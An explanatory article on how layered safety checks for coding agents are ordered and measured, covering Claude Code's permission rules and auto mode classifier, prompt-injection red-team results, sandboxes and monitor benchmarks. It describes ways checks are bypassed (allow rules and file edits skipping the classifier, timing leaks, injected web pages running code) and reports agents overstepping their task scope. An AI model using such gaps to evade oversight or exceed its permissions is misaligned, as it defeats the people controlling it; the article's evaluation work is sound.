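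Auditing a random sample of unflagged requests shows how much the first stage misses. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first stage flags 55,000 requests, including 900 of the harmful ones. If the service also sends a random 1% of the other 945,000 to the second stage, it makes 9,450 extra second-stage calls a day, an increase of 17%. On average, each day's sample contains one of the 100 missed requests. The audit therefore prevents almost no harm directly, but after three months it would contain about 90 misses, enough for a useful estimate of the first stage's recall.

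The second stage will overlook some of the first stage's misses in the sample, so people should also review part of the sample. Auditing only the requests that scored just below the threshold would probably find more misses per call, but it would exclude those that scored far below it. Operators can also send known harmful test requests through the complete system. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, and tests of the classifiers alone would not reveal such bugs.

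Refusals should not reveal which stage caused them. If attackers can tell, they can work on one stage at a time instead of getting past all of them at once. Identical wording may not be enough, because a pause before a refusal suggests that a slower check has run. In a similar SSL flaw, differences in error messages and delays helped attackers recover encrypted text. Making every request wait equally long would hide the difference but give up much of the speed that the cascade was meant to preserve.

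Vague refusals also make it harder for legitimate users to understand why they were blocked. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, so they may be able to continue without learning which check stopped them.

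## Rules that let an action skip later checks

An allow rule lets any action that matches a pattern proceed without further checks, unlike the first stage of a cascade, which examines every request before passing it. Developers write allow rules so that an agent doesn't have to wait for approval every time it runs the same test. A deny rule refuses a matching action, and an ask rule refers it to a person. When two rules match the same action, the pipeline needs a way to choose between them.

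### When an allow rule and a deny rule both match

Suppose a company has two rules for an agent that can use a cloud provider's command-line tool. One denies all of the tool's commands, and the other allows the command that lists the company's storage folders. When the agent tries to list the folders, both rules match.

| Order in the list | First match wins | Deny always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Allow listing folders, then deny all cloud commands | Runs | Blocked |
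| Deny all cloud commands, then allow listing folders | Blocked | Blocked |

How a pipeline resolves conflicting rules determines who can make exceptions. "First match wins" makes exceptions easy, but anyone who can add a rule at the top of the list can override a prohibition further down. "Deny always wins" prevents that, but it also stops the security team from banning a tool in general while permitting one harmless command. The team has to ban the dangerous commands one by one instead, and may miss some.

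According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a narrow rule has no priority over a broad one. A matching deny rule therefore always overrides ask and allow rules, which is why the agent in the example could not list the folders. File rules allow limited exceptions within the deny list. One entry can block every file whose name ends in `.env`, and a later entry can exempt `sample.env`. The exemption has no effect if it comes first. It also applies only to rules from the same settings source, so a project can't unblock a file that the organization has blocked.

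An installed extension called a "mod" can get around this order by approving an action that a deny rule refuses. This can happen if the machine has no organization-managed settings and the user isn't logged in with a Team or Enterprise account.

### The ceiling on what a later check can catch

Suppose a content check catches 83% of the harmful actions it receives, but 10% of harmful actions match an allow rule and never reach it. The check then catches at most 0.9 × 0.83 = 74.7% of all harmful actions. Even a perfect check would catch no more than 90%.

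The 10% is a share of harmful actions, not of all actions. Allow rules that cover most of an agent's work do not weaken security if none of that work can do harm, but a rarely used rule can weaken it greatly if it covers the most dangerous commands.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that imply a much lower ceiling on the share of out-of-scope actions a classifier can catch. The researchers gave Claude Code, running in auto mode, 128 server-maintenance requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. Of the 253 resulting actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to its classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it received, and the system as a whole missed 81%. These rates imply that about 36% of out-of-scope actions skipped the classifier,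 so even a perfect classifier would have caught only about 64%. The gap was widest in clean-up tasks. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file.

### The three tiers of auto mode

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Permission rules and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, settle some actions at once.
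2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

Anthropic justifies the second tier by noting that developers can review edits later through version control, and that routine coding would otherwise wait for the classifier. This reasoning holds for source code but is weaker for the files in Ji and colleagues' test, where the edit itself was the harmful action.

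The tiers remain in the current product, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists many exceptions to them. Changes to protected locations, such as Claude Code's own settings folder, go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches. A command that asks for network access to particular hosts also goes to the classifier, because the allow rule approves the command but not the hosts. In an optional setting called Code Mode, the agent writes code that calls tools, and the classifier reviews the code once before it runs but does not review the individual calls.

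When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as those for any shell command, any Python command or any script run through a package manager. Otherwise, the commands most capable of doing damage would skip the classifier. Claude Code restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode.

Rules that let an action skip later checks are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Some 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. For many users,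 then, the alternative to auto mode is no review of the riskiest commands.

Narrow allow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic warns that they can still let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't anticipate. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands during auto mode, but it delays each command. That delay seems reasonable for sensitive repositories, since the rules save only seconds.

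Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit can run into the same problem. They can supply a function that approves or refuses tool calls, but it is the last of six steps. According to Anthropic, the kit's TypeScript version prints a warning if an earlier step is likely to approve calls before they reach that function.

### What the reasoning stage releases

The classifier is itself a two-stage cascade. The first stage is fast. It outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage evaluates the same material and reasons before it decides. The prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation.

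In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates after the fast stage and after both stages. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming that all the ordinary tool calls were harmless.

| Test set | Fast stage only | Both stages | Released by the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% | 810 of 850 flagged calls (95%) |
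| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% false negatives | 17% | About 5 of 49 flagged actions (11%) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% false negatives | 5.7% | 39 of 982 flagged attempts (4%) |

The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number.

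The reasoning stage releases a much larger share of false alarms than of real dangers. It reduces the proportion of harmless calls that the classifier blocks from about one in 12 to one in 250. But it also causes the classifier to miss about two and a half times as many overeager actions and three times as many of the synthetic attempts.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning a force push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

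Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, in which the agent could justify a bad action, and the tool results, which could contain injected instructions. Including this text made the classifier worse on the overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

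The agent still reads the tool results, after the probe described earlier screens them. To succeed, an injected instruction must therefore get the agent, despite any warning from the probe, to take an action that the classifier accepts without having read the instruction.

The classifier also follows an order of precedence, which Anthropic describes in four levels:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user wants. The default covers sending private data to outsiders.
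2. Soft denials block other dangerous actions, such as force pushes.
3. Allow exceptions can override soft denials.
4. A specific request from the user can override the soft denials that remain.

Under these rules, a specific request such as "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, but a general one such as "clean up the repo" doesn't. This order lets an exception override a denial, which the order of the permission rules doesn't allow. A developer's personal exception can override a soft denial set by the organization, so an organization that wants an absolute ban has to use a hard denial or an ordinary deny rule. A project's own settings can't add classifier rules. Otherwise, a downloaded project's settings could approve its dangerous commands, much as they could once suppress Claude Code's trust question.

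When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach, so a false positive usually adds one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user instead. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code does not run the action.

### Requests that leave their limits unstated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents on the same 128 maintenance requests. Claude Code 2.1.311 used Claude Sonnet 5 as its classifier, whereas the original auto mode used Sonnet 4.6. For Codex, they required approval for changes inside its sandbox. Their rates exclude actions that skipped each product's checker.

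| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

These rates are poor partly because the checkers often lacked the information they needed. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. For example, a user might ask for old test files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

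Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of blocking authorized actions from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. An operator who can write down such limits should probably do so before paying for a better checker. However, the added limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would write less complete ones.

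The checker is inconsistent, which violates premise 1. It made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds on the same 24 actions. This inconsistency is why the starting figure of 67% differs from the 13 of 24 (54%) in the table.

Yang and colleagues also measured how withholding tool results affects a checker's errors. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. They had nine models judge such commands under a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. When given the limits but no tool results, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when given the tool results. They did not test injected text in the checker's input, so the results don't show how much of this improvement an attacker could undo.

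A stronger classifier can appear to improve security just by refusing to answer. When Yang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus had refused every request at the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Human approval compared with automated review

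Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans in August 2026 and is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Anthropic supported the change with a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

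The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. A veto series, in which either check can block a command, would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human approval would have added very little to auto mode here. Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

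The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving. Developers who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and real users approve 97% of permission prompts. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. Auto mode's 89% therefore doesn't predict how well it would do on cases like those in Yang and colleagues' test, where the danger depends on who owns a file.

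People did much better in an experiment that gave them fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group approved or rejected each action, one relied on a model to review them, and one set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

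The published differences imply that individual approval blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, automated review about 54%, and standing rules about 40%. The small gap between the first two may be due to chance. The reviewing model wasn't the one Claude Code uses, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's study. But it suggests that how well people review actions depends heavily on how many prompts they get and whether they can understand them.

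Standing rules did worst because they rarely decided whether an action could go ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

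### Attacks by outsiders and the case for sandboxes

Two outside organizations attacked auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

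The other organization, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test therefore provides good evidence about the models' resistance to these attacks but little evidence of what the classifier adds.

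The benefit of automated review was easier to measure in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to current models.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts after a request to summarize a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each success rate came from only five runs.

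When auto mode first appeared, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based protections are unreliable because they are non-deterministic. He wants agents to run in a sandbox where fixed rules restrict access to files and the network. He also pointed out that the default exceptions allow an agent to install the software packages a project lists. If the list doesn't specify exact versions, the agent could install a malicious new release without breaking any rule.

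After the August study, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

His argument is strongest for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until the classifier makes a mistake, whereas a blocked network connection stays blocked however persuasive the text is. It is weaker for overeager agents, because a sandbox that lets an agent push to a repository won't stop it from overwriting a colleague's work there. Anthropic also considers sandboxes harder to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring.

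A classifier and a sandbox can work together. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no network access by default. The agent names the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. If it approves, the sandbox lets that command reach only those hosts. A mistaken approval can still give the command access to the wrong host, but not to the whole network.

A sandbox can also give the check better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container before deciding whether to approve it. A language model reviews a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and sends the output to the agent; otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

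Caper was tested inside Claude Code against the built-in auto mode classifier, with the same agent and reviewing model for both. On 682 tasks with hidden risks, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% with auto mode to 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command started a destructive tool, the rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Neither the agent nor the reviewing model came from Anthropic, so the auto mode figures don't describe the product as Anthropic supplies it.

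Running the command first is safe only if the system can undo everything the command does. Caper therefore blocks outgoing connections during the trial run and reports any attempt to make one. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to reverse them. On the 682 tasks, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no approval (21.2% compared with 19.7%). They attribute this to passwords and keys that nobody could take back once the agent had sent them.

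## How the order changes the reported error rates

In Ji and colleagues' test, the auto mode classifier had a lower miss rate than the whole system because some actions never reached the classifier. Moving a check can change its measured error rates, even if its verdict on every request stays the same, because different requests may reach it.

### One check with three recall rates

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive, and checks A and B would each catch 800 of them if run alone. Both checks catch 700 of the requests, each catches 100 that the other misses, and the remaining 100 get past both.

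Suppose a veto series of two checks, A and B, receives 1,000 requests that it should block. A runs first and catches 800. B receives the remaining 200 and catches 100, so its conditional recall is 50%, although its standalone recall is 80%. If the operator swaps the checks, B's reported recall becomes 80% and A's becomes 50%, but the series still blocks the same 900 requests.

In an escalation cascade, the second check receives the 800 requests that the first check flagged. It confirms 700 of them, a conditional recall of 87.5%, and the cascade blocks those 700.

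Let *a* and *b* be the standalone recall of the first and second checks, and *j* the share of harmful requests that both catch. The second check's conditional recall is (*b* − *j*)/(1 − *a*) in a veto series and *j*/*a* in a cascade. If the checks' errors are independent, *j* = *ab* and both formulas give *b*. Here *ab* is 0.64 but *j* is 0.7, so the checks catch the same harmful requests more often than independent checks would, which lowers the second check's conditional recall in a series and raises it in a cascade.

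If B were an exact copy of A, its conditional recall would be 0% in a series and 100% in a cascade, and it would be useless in both. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two stages from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that a second stage adds nothing if it only repeats the first one's mistakes. A very high conditional recall in a cascade can therefore be a sign that B is redundant.

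An operator who wants to save money by dropping a check can also draw the wrong conclusion from the logs. In the series, the second check accounts for only 100 of the 900 blocks and misses half of the harmful requests it receives. Yet removing either check would let through 100 more harmful requests.

An earlier check can make a later one appear to fail when there was nothing to catch. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes a scanner that tests AI services for weaknesses. The scanner produced nine of the 12 expected findings, a recall of 75%. In the other three cases, a rate limiter had ended the session before the attack could work.

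### Harmless traffic and rare attacks

If the example also includes 99,000 harmless requests, each check alone would flag 1,000 of them, including 400 that both flag. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

| Check B | Alone or first | Second in a veto series | Second in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests received | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 800 | 100 | 700 |
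| Recall | 80% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Harmless requests received | 99,000 | 98,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.6% | 40% |
| Precision | 44% | 14% | 64% |

The 40% false-alarm rate comes from the position with the fewest false alarms. The rate is high because it is measured only on the 1,000 harmless requests that still look suspicious after the cascade's first stage has released the other 98,000. The cascade blocks 0.4% of all harmless traffic.

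Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. The whole series blocks 900 harmful and 1,600 harmless requests, so its precision is 36%, compared with 64% for the cascade. If only 100 of the 100,000 requests were harmful and the checks' error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 5% for the series and 15% for the cascade.

Published tests often contain far more attacks than operators encounter. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector in the paper's own experiments had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 203 alerts per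 1,000 sessions, and only 15 of them would be for actual attacks.

The false alarm rate also depended on the type of harmless traffic. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A cascade causes a similar shift, because its first stage releases the easy cases and passes the hard ones to the second. An operator therefore can't predict the second stage's false alarm rate from a test on ordinary traffic.

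### Misses that nobody counts

Calculating these rates requires knowing which requests were harmful. In practice, operators mostly investigate the requests that their checks have flagged. If they examine all 2,500 requests that the series blocked, they will find 900 harmful ones and no misses, so recall will appear to be 100%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually perform a biopsy only after an abnormal screening result, so they rarely learn about the patients whom the screening missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

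- Imaging finds something abnormal in 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50.
- The other 400 have normal images. Only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds disease in five.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, imaging caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal images, 50 had the disease, so the full 100 with abnormal images should include about 67 cases. Five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal images had it, which implies 50 cases among all 400. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The false positive rate improves from 42% to 9%, because most healthy patients never had a biopsy and were left out of the original figure.

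The problem is common in medical imaging research, even though researchers there have a name for it, verification bias. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* found potential verification bias in 211 of 776 articles on the accuracy of medical imaging, and only 17.1% of those 211 acknowledged it.

The remedy is the random audit of passed requests suggested earlier for cascades. Let *F* be the number of harmful requests among those flagged, *N* the number that passed, *n* the size of the sample and *m* the number of harmful requests in it. The estimated number of misses is *N* × *m*/*n*, so

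estimated recall = *F*/(*F* + *N* × *m*/*n*).

In the example, *F* is 900 and *N* is 97,500. If reviewers examine 9,750 of the passed requests and find ten harmful ones, they would estimate 100 misses in total and a recall of 90%. With only ten misses in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 83% to 95%.

A sample of 975 would contain one miss on average and none about 37% of the time. If it contained none, the estimated recall would be 100%, although finding no misses is consistent with a recall as low as about 75%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in their example, where finding one miss instead of two raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%.

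Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the items it labels as violations don't break the rule.

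Harmful requests are about equally rare among those that passed the series. A reviewer with the same false positive rate would wrongly count about ten harmless requests as misses, in addition to the ten real ones, and lower the estimated recall from 90% to 82%. If the operator knows the reviewer's false positive rate *f* and recall *r*, they can correct the measured share *p* to (*p* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). With so few apparent misses, having people check each one is simpler.

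Pinterest also favours content with many views and high risk scores when sampling, which raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of six to 11. It then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. Every item has some chance of selection, so the sample can still include violations with low scores. Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then get very large weights. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

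### The same guardrail at two points

Moving a check can also change what it reads about each request, which breaks premise 1. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect on agents that control a simulated household robot. A guardrail in this benchmark can run at one of three stages. At the perception stage it reads the instruction, at the planning stage it reads the finished plan, and at the control stage it examines each action just before the robot performs it.

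The table compares Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, using text only, at two of these stages. The tests used two different models as the robot's planner. The last two pairs of rows are averages over five kinds of jailbreak.

| Llama Guard | Planner | Perception | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe instructions blocked | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.68% | 18.39% |
| | GPT-4o | 2.68% | 21.67% |
| Attacks missed | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.31% | 48.33% |
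| | GPT-4o | 40.00% | 44.42% |
| Attacks that ended in harm | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.69% | 20.17% |
| | GPT-4o | 20.10% | 21.18% |

Checking at the later position produced about seven times as many false alarms with DeepSeek and did not catch more attacks on average. With DeepSeek, a second guardrail, EMBGuard, also blocked more safe instructions at the planning stage (26.76% compared with 18.06%). Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context, but they did not test this.

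Average miss rates don't show the large differences between attacks. One attack disguised harmful instructions in innocent wording. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard missed 67% of these instructions at the perception stage and 48% at the planning stage, probably because the plan made the harm easier to recognize. Against an automated attack that kept rewriting the instruction, the miss rate rose from 15% at the perception stage to 41% at the planning stage. A guardrail's published error rates therefore apply only to the stage and the mix of attacks in the test.

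### Whether the alert comes in time

Recall also doesn't measure when a monitor raises the alarm. An alert counts as a detection whether it prevents an agent from deleting a database or comes after the deletion. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this difference. Language models generated its 9,429 records of coding agents at work from 127 patterns of real incidents. Each record of a rogue run marks the first step where the agent exceeds its task in a harmful or risky way.

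StepShield adds three measures:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alert comes at the first rogue step or up to three steps later.
- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first rogue step to the first alert. It is negative if the alerts tend to come too early.
- Tokens saved is the share of the agent's output, from the first rogue step onwards, that an alert could stop from taking effect.

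Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. The last column multiplies recall by the early intervention rate.

| Monitor | Recall | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Timely alerts, share of all rogue runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 2% |
| Language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
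| Cascade of text patterns and language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |

The pattern monitor had a recall of 86.1%, but its timing was no better than choosing a random step in each run, which would score 24%. Its first alert came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so many of the alerts counted as detections were false alarms in runs that later turned rogue. The language model usually raised its alert at the first rogue step, and its timely alerts could have stopped 91.2% of the output that followed.

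StepShield gives no credit for a premature alert, although stopping the agent at that point would still prevent the later harm. A monitor can therefore have a low early intervention rate because it alerts too early rather than too late. This distinction hardly matters for the pattern monitor, since few developers would accept a monitor that interrupts 78% of clean runs.

In the cascade, the patterns settled 74.2% of steps without a call to the language model, which cut the cost from $0.30 to about $0.08 per 1,000 steps. But the patterns settled a step whenever their confidence was high, even if the result was wrong. The cascade caught fewer rogue runs than either of its parts alone and flagged about eight times as many clean runs as the language model did alone. The 74.2% figure is a good measure of savings but not of accuracy, and it comes from a larger set of runs than the error rates do.

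The error rates changed with the data. On another 1,278 runs, the patterns flagged 18.6% of clean runs and the language model flagged 36.4%, whereas in the earlier data the patterns had flagged the larger share. Felicia and colleagues consider the newer figures less reliable because the runs came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns.

### Baselines chosen with hindsight

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found a related problem in tests of safety routers, which read each request and choose which of several models should answer it. A router is worthwhile only if it leads to less harm than sending every request to the best single model. One major benchmark picks that model using the same test data on which it scores the router. An operator can't do this, because nobody knows which model will do best on future requests.

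Bhatti and Vaddina measured the advantage of hindsight as the difference in harm between the model that did best on the training data and the one that did best on the test data. On one set of 393 harmful requests, the difference was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when they split the requests at random. It grew to 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test requests came from categories absent from the training data. On AgentDojo, the difference became seven to nine times as large when they held out whole groups of tasks.

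This reversed the conclusion about the router. With unfamiliar categories, the router caused 3.6 to 8.2 points more harm than the model chosen with hindsight, but on average 0.7 to 3.1 points less than the model chosen on training data. This small advantage had little to do with judging individual requests, because in 82% to 91% of the groups of models tested, the router sent every request to the model the operator would have chosen from the training data.

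The size of the effect is uncertain. Only three of seven data sets met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, although three of the other four included models with no recorded harm, which left little room for a difference. With all 44 models, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when a verdict of harm from either of two judges counted, but 1.2 points when one of those judges was used alone. For the benchmark that Bhatti and Vaddina criticize, choosing the baseline with hindsight made no difference when the full set of models was available.

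A router chooses the model before the agent has read any tool results, so it also can't react to a prompt injection in one of them. On AgentDojo, a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points.

An operator who tries all six orders of three checks and publishes the best result uses hindsight in the same way. It is better to choose the order on one set of requests and measure its performance on another that includes unfamiliar kinds of attack. Performance can drop severely on new data. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.999 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.520, about the same as guessing, on a different one.

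### What an operator should publish

Six kinds of figures would let outsiders interpret a pipeline's error rates:

- End-to-end recall and false positive rates, because these describe what gets through and what users lose. A test should not count a task as a success if the agent completed it through an unauthorized action. For precision, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving a range of plausible attack rates, since operators rarely know the real one.
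- Standalone and conditional rates for each check. The standalone rate helps predict what would happen if the check moved, and the conditional rate describes its work in its current place. Anthropic's separate figures for auto mode's fast stage and for both stages together are a useful model. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) runs every test query through the selected cascade and counts each stage's errors as a share of all queries, so the stages' figures have the same denominator.
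- The share of traffic that skipped each check, and the reason, such as an allow rule, a cached answer or a confident first stage. A check's error rates don't cover these requests, but an audit can estimate how many of them were harmful.
- The size of the audit sample, how the operator drew it and how many misses it contained. Finding no misses among 100 passed requests is consistent with a miss in up to about 3% of them. With 100,000 requests, the limit is about 0.003%.
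- The delay between the first harmful step and the moment the system stops the agent, because harm can continue until then. The full distribution is more useful than an average, in which early and late alerts cancel out. StepShield's language model had an average gap of −0.4 steps, although 93% of its alerts came at or after the first rogue step.
- How often each check times out or fails, and what happens to the request. Letting the request through rewards attackers who overload the check, while blocking it can make the check look more effective than it is. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that screens water networks for cyberattacks and faults, never treats a failed call to its fast screen as harmless and always sends the case to a slower reviewer.
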